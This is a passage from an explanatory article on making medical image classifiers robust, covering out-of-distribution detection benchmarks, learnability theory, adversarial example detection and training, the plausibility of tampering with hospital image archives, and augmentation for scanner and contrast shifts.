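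Developers can't assume that the method that works best on everyday photographs will also work best on medical images. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, scores based on probabilities or logits did better than scores based on features, the reverse of the medical result. Gutbrod and colleagues think the lower contrast of medical images and the small number of labels may explain the difference, but they leave the question open.

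### Unfamiliar 3D scans

*OpenMIBOOD* covers only classification. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues tested detectors alongside two segmentation networks in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2023). One network outlines nodules in chest CT scans, and the other outlines a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve in brain MRI scans. The 13 tests used scans from other scanners, patient groups and parts of the body, as well as simulated faults such as blurring and patient movement.

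The best of six existing methods let through an average of 31% of the unfamiliar scans (a mean FPR95 of 0.31). This method summarises the network's features in a short list of numbers and measures the distance to the nearest training scan. The four methods not designed for segmentation let through between 59% and 84%, and random guessing would let through 95%.

The researchers then built a much simpler detector without a neural network. It counts how many points in a scan have each brightness and compares these counts with those of the training scans. Its mean FPR95 was 0.25, and in five of the seven MRI tests it missed essentially none of the unfamiliar scans. The neural methods had evidently failed to use information that was easy to find. The result also shows a weakness in the benchmark, because a detector can do well on those five tests using brightness alone. In two of them, even the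 volume of the outlined tumour was enough to identify nearly all the unfamiliar scans.

Brightness was far less useful for chest CT, where the brightness detector missed 88% of scans from different scanners. The best method missed 73%.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

Vasiliuk and colleagues also measured how well the networks outlined the unfamiliar scans, which shows whether the detectors caught the scans with poor outlines. For brain MRI, several methods caught nearly every scan from the new scanners. The average Dice score on those scans was 0.89, barely below the 0.92 on familiar ones, so rejecting them would have discarded mostly good outlines. For chest CT, the Dice score fell from 0.50 to 0.18, yet most of the scans passed. Vasiliuk and colleagues caution that the scanner may not be the only difference between their datasets, but whatever the cause, the detectors did not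 reject more scans where the outlines were worse.

An OOD detector estimates whether an image resembles the training data, not whether the classifier's answer is right. Suppose the pneumonia classifier is right on 90% of scans at the hospital that supplied its training data and on 88% at a second hospital, where the scanner leaves a recognisable grain. A perfect OOD detector rejects every scan from the second hospital. If each hospital supplies 1,000 scans, the detector discards 880 correct answers from the second to stop 120 wrong ones, and it accepts all the scans from the first, including the 100 that the classifier misreads. Over all 2,000 scans, its AUROC is 100% for telling the hospitals apart but only about 53% for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

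Models often make many errors on familiar images. The three classifiers in *OpenMIBOOD* had F1 scores of 82%, 80% and 74% on in-distribution test images. F1 combines the share of a label's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the classifier finds. The chest CT network had a Dice score of only 0.50 on familiar scans. A perfect input check would stop none of these errors, so a hospital also needs a measure of how uncertain each answer is.

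Benchmarks can reward rejecting inputs that the network handles correctly. One of the MRI tests uses healthy brains as the unfamiliar scans. The correct output for a brain without a tumour is an empty outline, and segmentation networks often produce one, but the benchmark still counts rejecting the scan as a success. Vasiliuk and colleagues suggest counting a rejection as a mistake when the network's output was correct.

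Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. OpenOOD v1.5, an earlier benchmark for everyday photographs, groups images with covariate shift and familiar images together, so a detector scores lower if it flags the shifted ones. Gutbrod and colleagues argue for separating the two groups, because medical training data are often too scarce to make a model work on every scanner, and a hospital may then need to know that the scanner has changed. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses of the detector. A hospital that connects a new scanner needs one warning, so that someone tests the model on a batch of its scans, rather than a rejection for every patient.

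### Most alarms are false when unfamiliar images are rare

Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its check catches half of the unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which is roughly how ViM performed on average in *OpenMIBOOD*. The check then flags 50 unfamiliar images, misses the other 50, and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Staff receive 545 flagged images, of which only about 9% are unfamiliar.

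If π is the share of unfamiliar images, t the share of them that the check catches, and f the share of familiar images that it rejects, then the share of correct flags is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When π is 1%, most flags are false alarms, even with an excellent detector. In a set of 10,000 images, a detector that caught all 100 unfamiliar ones but also rejected 5% of the rest would raise 595 flags, of which 17% would be correct. For half the flags to be correct when the detector catches 50 unfamiliar images, it could wrongly reject only 50 of the 9,900 familiar ones, or about 0.5%. A developer can loosen the threshold to reach that rate, but more unfamiliar images will then pass.

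This problem doesn't affect AUROC or FPR95, because neither depends on π. Benchmarks also tend to reverse the proportions found in deployment, with more unfamiliar inputs than familiar ones. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, the average test set of shifted or OOD images is between 3 and 59 times as large as the familiar test set, depending on the benchmark. The instrument benchmark has 427 familiar test images and an average of 25,350 images in each shifted or OOD test set. At those proportions, the hospital's check would raise about 12,675 correct flags and 21 false ones, so 99.8% of its flags would be correct, compared with 9% in the hospital.

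Staff who find that ten flags in eleven are wrong may stop reviewing them carefully. The check still reduces unfamiliar images from 1% to about 0.5% of those reaching the classifier. Whether that justifies 495 unnecessary reviews depends on how much harm an unfamiliar image can do.

### What an algorithm can learn from familiar images alone

Better scores might reduce these failures, but there could also be limits that no score can overcome. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, looked for such limits. In their setting, an algorithm receives n labelled familiar images and no unfamiliar ones. It must produce a rule h that gives each new image a known label or rejects it. If α is the share of unfamiliar images at deployment, the rule's risk is

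R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

where R_in is its average loss on familiar images and R_out its average loss on unfamiliar ones. Detection is *learnable* if some algorithm's expected risk approaches that of the best available rule as n grows. The algorithm must also approach it at a guaranteed rate that is the same for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

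Overlap between the two distributions can make this impossible. In an extreme case, an unknown disease produces scans that look exactly like ordinary ones, and the only decision is whether to accept or reject. If a fraction α of scans are unfamiliar, accepting everything has a risk of α and rejecting everything has a risk of 1 − α. The best rule therefore accepts everything when 10% of scans are unfamiliar and rejects everything when 90% are, with a risk of 10% in both cases. But the algorithm has only familiar scans, and no number of them can show which case it is in. Accepting everything gives a risk of 90% in the second case, rejecting everything gives 90% in the first, and any compromise gives at least 50% in one of them.

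Fang and colleagues prove that detection is therefore not learnable if the distributions are unrestricted, except in the trivial case where every available rule accepts and rejects the same images. Even without the overlap, detection remains unlearnable when three conditions hold: every possible image is rejected by some available rule, there is no limit to how many images a rule can accept, and the set of rules has a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of images that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite value is normally enough for ordinary classification to be learnable, and neural networks generally have one. Roughly speaking, the unfamiliar images could lie in any gap between the familiar ones, and a limited set of rules cannot exclude every gap.

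Fang and colleagues also show that if the two distributions don't overlap and the classifier is a fully connected network, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result gives little practical assurance. Learnability only describes what happens as the training set grows without limit, and even a 100 × 100 pixel greyscale image has 256^10,000 possible values, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

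Another setting limits the familiar data to a finite number of possible distributions, which is closer to practice because developers have only a few training datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when a *compatibility* condition holds. For each familiar distribution, a single rule must simultaneously come arbitrarily close to the best possible result on the familiar images and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany them. One rule might plausibly accept chest X-rays and reject images of both knees and dogs, but no rule can accept ordinary scans and reject scans of a disease that look the same.

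According to Fang and colleagues, detection is learnable for far-OOD images that clearly differ in both content and style. This is consistent with ViM's 55% on cataract surgery and bowel images, because learnability means that a suitable algorithm exists, without guaranteeing that any particular score is one. They conclude that developers should expect to need different detectors for different situations.

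The impossibility results don't depend on using a fixed threshold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends them to AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds. The results depend more on requiring one guaranteed rate across all distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive under a weaker, *non-uniform* definition of learnability, which drops that requirement. Detection may then succeed with enough data, but a hospital would not necessarily know in advance how much is enough.

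### Deliberately altered images

Developers can train a second model to detect adversarial images as they arrive. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models for Cancer Imaging*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested five such detectors on lung CT scans, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They wanted to protect classifiers that decide whether an image shows a malignancy. With a perturbation budget of 0.004, about one grey level in 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard attack cut the classifiers' accuracy from 75% to 26% on CT, from 76% to 24% on mammograms and from 92% to 8% on MRI.

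The researchers trained the detectors on normal images and on images altered by one attack algorithm, then tested them against three attack algorithms. Against the attack above, the best detector on CT and mammograms, a neural network, was 100% accurate on both and 90% accurate on MRI. The weakest, which applied a simpler classifier to a network's features, was 91% accurate on CT, 67% on mammograms and 87% on MRI. Accuracy generally fell as the alterations became smaller. Smaller alterations also do less damage, but those the detector misses may still be harmful.

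Joel and colleagues compared detection with adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on altered images. Their test sets contained both normal and altered images, and the unprotected classifiers were right about half the time. Detection raised accuracy to 76% on CT, 76% on mammograms and 74% on MRI. Adversarial training gave 76%, 67% and 88%. The two sets of figures measure different things, because the detection scores left out the altered images that the detector caught and counted as errors the normal images it wrongly rejected, while the classifier with adversarial training had to classify every image. A system that rejects half its inputs and gets 76% of the rest right is much less useful than one that gets 76% of everything right, unless the hospital only wants altered images rejected. Using both defences gave 78%, 70% and 80%, which beat either one alone only on CT.

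These tests used one type of classifier and three fixed attacks on it. Detectors tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against attacks designed to evade them. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) found this for almost all the out-of-distribution detectors they examined.

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is only slightly easier than classification, even though a detector doesn't have to recover the right answer when it notices that something is wrong. A detector is robust on an image x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance ε of x. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust on x up to distance ε/2.

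The constructed classifier receives an altered image x̂, at most ε/2 from the original image x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label for it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image. The search always succeeds because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. The detector never mislabels an image it accepts within that distance, so the returned label is correct. For example, a detector that is robust to changes of up to 8 grey levels yields a classifier that is robust to changes of up to 4.

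Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects any image that has another image within ε/2 of it that the classifier labels differently. The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

For a neural network, the search would take far too much computation, so the construction is not a practical defence. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are believable. For example, if a detector has 90% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs, then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 must also exist. The best classifier known at the time, without extra training data, reached about 79%. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 implied a classifier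 far more robust than any then known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

One objection is that an impractically slow classifier might well be more robust than any practical one, in which case the implied breakthroughs would not be surprising. Tramèr replies that nobody has found a way to gain such robustness from extra computation, and that the evidence suggests the main limit is a shortage of data. His construction needs no more training data than the detector did. This reply is weaker than the theorem because it depends on what researchers knew at the time. But among defences with mathematical proofs of robustness, the best results for detection and classification closely matched the factor of two. A detector is therefore unlikely to solve the problem for a developer who cannot make a classifier robust to small changes.

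## Adversarial training: fitting the model to worst-case changes

Adversarial training, which Joel and colleagues compared with their detectors, trains a model on images that contain the most harmful small changes developers can find. A very simple classifier shows why small changes can do so much harm.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Suppose it diagnoses pneumonia when this score is positive, the image has 1,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 8/255 lowers each pixel that has a positive weight and raises each pixel that has a negative one. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but all 1,000 shifts go the same way, so the total is

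ε Σ|w_i| = 8/255 × 1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 0.31

A scan's score drops from 0.3 to about −0.01, and the classifier now labels the scan healthy, although no pixel has changed by more than about 3% of its range.

Random noise changes the score far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the shifts cancel out and the score typically changes by about 0.01. A developer who tested the classifier only with noise would wrongly conclude that it was stable. For weights of the same size, the difference is larger in larger images, because the change an attacker can cause grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the change from noise grows only with the square root of that number.

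A neural network behaves almost linearly over a small enough range, where the *gradient* of the loss takes the place of a linear model's weights. The gradient is the rate at which the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) changes with each pixel, so an attacker can use its signs to choose which way to move every pixel.

### The training loop

Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst version of each training image within the budget, rather than on the image itself. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective in this form:

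min_w E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

Here w stands for all the network's weights, E is the average over images x and labels y, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. The attacker chooses δ to solve the inner maximization, and the developer chooses w to solve the outer minimization.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The software starts with a small random change δ and repeats this update:

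δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, then cuts back any total change that exceeds the limit ε. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, if a pixel has already risen by 7/255, another upward step would bring its total change to 9/255, and clipping reduces that to 8/255. After perhaps ten steps, the software adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label. It then attacks the next batch using the updated network, so the attacks change as the network learns.

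Every attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that with ten steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues put the factor at about ten in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026).

Training for longer can also make the network less robust, a problem called *robust overfitting*. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a small network whose accuracy on altered test images jumped after the 100th pass through the training data, when training first switched to smaller weight updates. Its accuracy then fell as training continued. Mouton and colleagues guarded against robust overfitting by attacking a separate validation set during training and stopping early.

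### TRADES and its trade-off parameter

The objective above uses only altered images. A widely used alternative from 2019, called TRADES, has one term for the original image and another for the effect of altering it:

loss = CE(y, f(x)) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the original image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities for the altered image are from those for the original, and is 0 if they are identical. The developer chooses β, which sets how heavily the loss penalizes a change of answer relative to a wrong answer.

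Suppose two networks classify a scan that shows pneumonia. The first gives pneumonia a probability of 90% on the original scan and 60% on the altered one, and the second gives 80% and 70%. The first network has the lower cross-entropy, 0.11 against 0.22, but the higher divergence, 0.23 against 0.03. With β = 0, which is ordinary training, the first network has the lower loss. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues and Mouton and colleagues both used, its loss is 1.24 and the second network's is 0.35. The second network has the lower loss when β is above about 0.6.

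The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises a change in the answer even if the original answer was wrong. A network that misclassifies a scan the same way before and after the attack incurs no penalty from this term.

### Why evaluators use a standard set of attacks

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The measured share depends on the quality of the attack, so researchers who test their own defence with a weak attack will overestimate its robustness. Some defences make the gradient useless without making the network more robust. PGD then fails to find harmful changes that still exist.

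Most researchers now use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) explain in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* that three of the attacks use the network's gradients and the fourth, Square Attack, needs only its outputs, so a defence that merely hides its gradients is unlikely to score well. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

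RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. On its list for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, four published defences score between 0% and 1.4%, compared with 0% for an undefended network.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, which modifies an already trained network, kept 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to MeanSparse, and another defence's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites such adapted attacks so that new defences don't just become good at resisting AutoAttack.

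### Progress on CIFAR-10

The table shows accuracies, in percent, for some entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at a budget of about 8/255. Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Method | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| PGD training | 2018 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| With 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.7 | 66.1 |
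| With 50 million better synthetic images | 2023 | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to explain why the best robust accuracy was still only about 71% when ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula becomes

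L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains.

The formula showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training set. A network less than a third of its size did about 1 percentage point better with the same amount of computation, and a larger run then reached 73.7% robust accuracy. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that approaching this limit would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

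To find out what the limit meant, three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best network. On average, they labelled about 64% correctly. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, as the researchers assumed, human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. The sample was small, all three people knew the project, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Even so, their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the attack had evidently removed information that people need.

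The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some of these images showed nothing recognisable, and in 39% of the invalid images most human viewers made the same wrong choice as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Part of the network's 26% error rate therefore comes from a fault in the test. The same fault could be worse in medical images, where a budget of 8/255 might erase or create a faint haze in a lung. A classifier that gave the same answer before and after such a change would be failing to respond to a sign of disease.

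Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first in a copy of the leaderboard from April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first in June. Robustness is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels instead of ten. In April 2026 the top RobustBench entry for that dataset had 42.7% robust accuracy and 75.2% ordinary accuracy.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report the defended network's ordinary and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy of an undefended one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. It subtracts a reference accuracy from each model's ordinary accuracy, so a negative result is a loss. One reference is the accuracy of the best undefended model on the same dataset. Another is the accuracy of an undefended model with the same or a similar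 architecture, which gives a better measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean ordinary accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Gap to best model (points) | Gap to similar architecture (points) | Exact matches only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
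| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

In the second row, the budget limits the length of the whole change, √(Σδ_i²), which Bunzel describes as a weaker threat. Only two models did better than their matched reference, each by about 0.4 points.

Bunzel took the reference figures from published sources and did not retrain any models. For 94 models, he used the figure for a related architecture because he had none for the exact one. The choice of reference can change the conclusion when the gap is small. RobustBench's undefended network has an ordinary accuracy of 94.8%, only 1.1 points above the most robust model, but Bunzel uses a published figure of 96.0% for the same architecture. These averages also include models from as early as 2018, and the average ordinary accuracy of robust ImageNet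 models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

Adversarial training may have a drawback specific to medical images. Mouton and colleagues tested whether networks diagnose partly from patterns that people can't see and that a tiny change can reverse. They used five sets of small medical images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. For each training image that an ordinary network classified correctly, they picked a label at random, altered the image until the network gave that label, and stored the altered image under it. To a specialist, the new training set would look like the old one with random labels. They trained a second network on this new set and tested it on unaltered images with the true labels.

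The second network's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each label) was 59% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. It should have done no better than chance if the altered images contained no useful invisible patterns, so these patterns carry diagnostic information.

Adversarial training discourages a network from using these patterns. It lowered balanced accuracy on ordinary test images by 2 to 12 points. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue slides and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. Under AutoAttack, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74% accuracy, while the ordinary networks fell to nearly zero.

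The adversarially trained networks also did better on four of the five datasets when the researchers blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast. On the retinal scans, their average score across these distortions was 60.9%, compared with 27.7% for the ordinary networks. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit because the images were only 32 pixels wide and the ordinary networks had no training on these distortions.

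### Is the trade-off inherent?

Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, according to which the loss of accuracy is inherent and would remain even with perfect training. The usual argument starts from the definitions that Redgrave and Czajka adopt. Take a task with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature g is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, and *robust* if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

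useful: E[y · g(x)] > 0  robust: E[min_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} y · g(x + δ)] > 0

In the linear example, a feature that agrees with the label by 0.3 on average is useful. An attacker who can shift the feature by 0.31 makes that average slightly negative, so the feature isn't robust. An ordinary classifier gains accuracy from this feature, but a classifier that must withstand the attack can't rely on it. Mouton and colleagues showed experimentally that medical images contain such features.

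Other researchers blame the loss of ordinary accuracy on the training methods or a shortage of data. Redgrave and Czajka argue that standard adversarial training discards more than it needs to. During training, they don't alter pixels that a person or another network has marked as important, and they report higher ordinary accuracy with high robustness. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, ordinary and robust accuracy have both risen since 2019, helped by enormous synthetic training sets. They would not have risen together if improving one always meant giving up a fixed amount of the other.

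Some medical studies found no drop in performance from adversarial training. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), it made no statistically significant difference to how well a network judged CT image quality. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) adapted five robust networks from RobustBench to detect fractures in X-rays. These networks scored between 97.6% and 99.2% on unaltered images, compared with 93.5% for a standard network. The comparison is weak evidence, because the networks had different architectures and the researchers retrained only the final layer of each.

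Both sides can be right about different parts of the loss of accuracy. If a sign of disease is so faint that a change within the budget can reverse it, no amount of data will let a robust classifier use it, and developers can only accept the loss or choose a smaller budget. If the classifier has simply seen too few examples to learn the signs that survive such changes, more data should help. The history of CIFAR-10 results suggests that much of the early loss came from too little data. More data is a less practical solution in medicine, where few developers could assemble the 300 million synthetic images used for the current best result. The loss probably also depends on the task, since a clear fracture line should survive a small change better than the fine texture of a tissue slide.

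### What the measured figure guarantees

A robust accuracy of 73.7% means that on 73.7% of the test images, none of the attacks found a change within the budget that made the classifier wrong. Unlike a certificate, it doesn't prove that no such change exists. The true figure is at most 73.7%, because a better attack may succeed where these failed.

The figure also applies only to the kind and size of change in the test. If the attacker in the linear example could change each pixel by 16/255 instead of 8/255, the score would move by 0.63, and a classifier that withstood the smaller change might fail. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar limit for plainly visible changes. Networks they trained on photographs partly covered by coloured geometric patterns became more robust to patterns with new shapes, but not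 to patterns in new colours.

### Would anyone alter a hospital's images?

Hospitals store their scans in a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS. *CT-GAN* (2019) reports that a quick search found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet, and argues that a motivated attacker could probably reach the images in a chosen hospital. According to *Jekyll* (2021), the *CT-GAN* researchers tested this with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and intercepted scans and staff passwords. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls radiology a prime target for cyberattacks and says many PACS still lack modern security features. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) describes the weakness of machine-learning models as a significant obstacle to using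 them in medicine.

Access to the images does not by itself make an invisible alteration worthwhile. *Jekyll* argues that traditional adversarial attacks are ineffective when a professional examines the image, since the radiologist will still see the disease. An attacker who can change the files can more effectively add or remove a tumour visibly, as *CT-GAN* does, which deceives the radiologist as well. Adversarial training offers little protection against this because the change far exceeds the budget. An invisible alteration also requires access to the model, or to a similar one on which to prepare an alteration that carries over. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) says an attack "could theoretically" suppress a diagnosis, and leaves open whether its own alterations would carry over to other models.

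The sceptics' argument is strong where a radiologist promptly reads every scan, but weaker where software acts first, as when a classifier decides which scans are read last. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* predicts that the threat will grow as hospitals connect such software to their archives. Even then, secure servers and digital signatures on image files would protect against both visible and invisible tampering without making the classifier less accurate.

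Mouton and colleagues' retinal scans give an idea of how common attacks would have to be. The ordinary network scored 82.9% on unaltered scans and about 0% under attack, and the network with adversarial training scored 72.6% and 59.0%. If a share q of scans is altered, the second network does better on average only when

72.6(1 − q) + 59.0q > 82.9(1 − q)

which requires q to exceed about 15%. No hospital is likely to face attacks on that scale. An average treats all errors alike, however, and an attacker would choose the patients for whom a wrong answer does the most harm or brings the most profit. For most hospitals, the networks' better results on blurred and noisy images may be a stronger reason to consider adversarial training, provided that training directly on such faults doesn't work just as well.

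## Training for ordinary variation: scanners, noise and patient groups

Most hospitals are far more likely to get a new scanner than to face an attack on their machine-learning system. Developers can prepare a network for ordinary variation like this by adding realistic faults to the training images, training on synthetic scans with random contrast and anatomy, or giving extra weight to the patients for whom the network does worst.

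### Why a pixel budget does not cover a new scanner

Suppose a new scanner raises the contrast by 20% around mid-grey, so that a pixel of value x becomes 0.5 + 1.2(x − 0.5). A pixel at 0.9 rises to 0.98, a change of about 20 grey levels out of 255. A robustness figure for changes of up to 8 levels per pixel doesn't apply here, even though a radiologist might barely notice the difference. A different stain can also shift the colour of a whole tissue slide by more than 8 levels. A new patient group brings images of different bodies rather than altered versions of existing images.

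Mouton and colleagues point out that a feature can be extremely sensitive to a tiny adversarial change but not to other shifts. Adversarial training may therefore discard a useful feature that would have worked on a new scanner.

Experimental results are mixed. Mouton and colleagues' adversarially trained networks usually performed better on distorted images, but *MNIST-C* (2019), which applies 15 kinds of distortion to handwritten digits, reports that earlier adversarial defences did not solve the problem. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that adversarially trained classifiers remained sensitive to changes in contrast in X-ray and ultrasound images. Adversarial training may help with ordinary variation, but developers have to test separately whether it does.

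### Augmentation with realistic faults

*Augmentation* means training a network on altered copies of the training images, usually with their original labels. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) lists realistic image faults for 12 medical datasets. Its list for chest X-rays includes noise, blur and changes in brightness and contrast. Tissue slides can have air bubbles and stain deposits, and photographs of skin can have black corners or text from the camera.

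For each training image, the software picks a fault at random from the right list, or leaves the image unchanged. It also picks the fault's strength at random, so a brightness factor might lie anywhere between 1.1 and 1.9. The fault must not remove the evidence for the label. If blur erases a faint haze and the label still says pneumonia, the network learns to report pneumonia in images that no longer show it.

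Without augmentation, the average AUROC on distorted test images was 84.1%. RandAugment, a general-purpose method that uses no medical knowledge, added 3.9 points, and augmenting with medical faults added 9.2. But the researchers measured the 9.2-point gain on the same kinds of fault they had used in training. When they tested on categories left out of training, such as all forms of blur, the gain was only 4.0 points. They present this as evidence that medical knowledge helps even with new faults, but a lead of 0.1 points over RandAugment is very weak support. The larger gain depends on developers correctly predicting which faults will occur.

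### Photographed X-rays and altered contrast

In *RoMIA*, Anand, Krithivasan and Roy (2024) tested a real change instead of a simulated one, using smartphone photographs of X-rays. Staff in places with few trained doctors sometimes send such photographs for analysis. The researchers trained six networks on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital, to detect five chest conditions, and tested them on photographs from another dataset, CheXphoto. The AUROC of ordinary networks was 10–14% lower on the photographs.

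Their method, RoMIA, has three steps:

1. Replace a quarter of the training images with versions that imitate glare, a tilted camera or the striped interference patterns that appear in photographs of screens.
2. Train briefly on blends of CheXpert images with 500 X-rays from a different source, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).
3. Remove some of the finest detail from each new image before classifying it, since most noise affects fine detail more than broad shapes.

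Together, the steps raised AUROC on the photographs by about 3–5% and cut misclassifications by an average of 22.6%. Each step helped on its own. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a gap remained between photographs and ordinary X-rays. On ordinary X-rays, they limited the loss from the third step to 0.005 in AUROC (on a scale from 0 to 1), but they don't report the combined effect of all three steps in the written results. They also acknowledge that glare, tilt and interference may have worked best because the test images were photographs. A new scanner or patient group might call for different changes.

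Martínez-Martínez and colleagues combined augmentation with adversarial training. Their loss function is

CE(y, f(x + δ)) + λ · JSD(f(x), f(g(x)), f(x + δ))

where x + δ is the attacked image and g(x) is an augmented copy. The first term trains the network to label the attacked image correctly. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average divergence of the three predictions from their mean, so it penalises the network for answering differently on the original, augmented and attacked images. The constant λ sets its weight.

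They tested the method on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 ultrasound frames. To create the shift, they artificially increased the contrast of the images, and for ultrasound they also tested a decrease. They measured performance on the original and shifted images with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome. Lower scores are better.

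| Images | Original images | Changed contrast | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Low Brier score, no loss of accuracy | Low Brier score, though simpler augmentation did better | Adversarial training alone was 3–5% more accurate against stronger attacks |
| Mammograms | Better Brier score than the other augmentation methods | Second to simple contrast augmentation | Best of all methods except against the strongest attacks |
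| Ultrasound | Some loss of accuracy | Worse than two other augmentation methods | Above 70% accuracy at the strongest attack, but never better than adversarial training alone |
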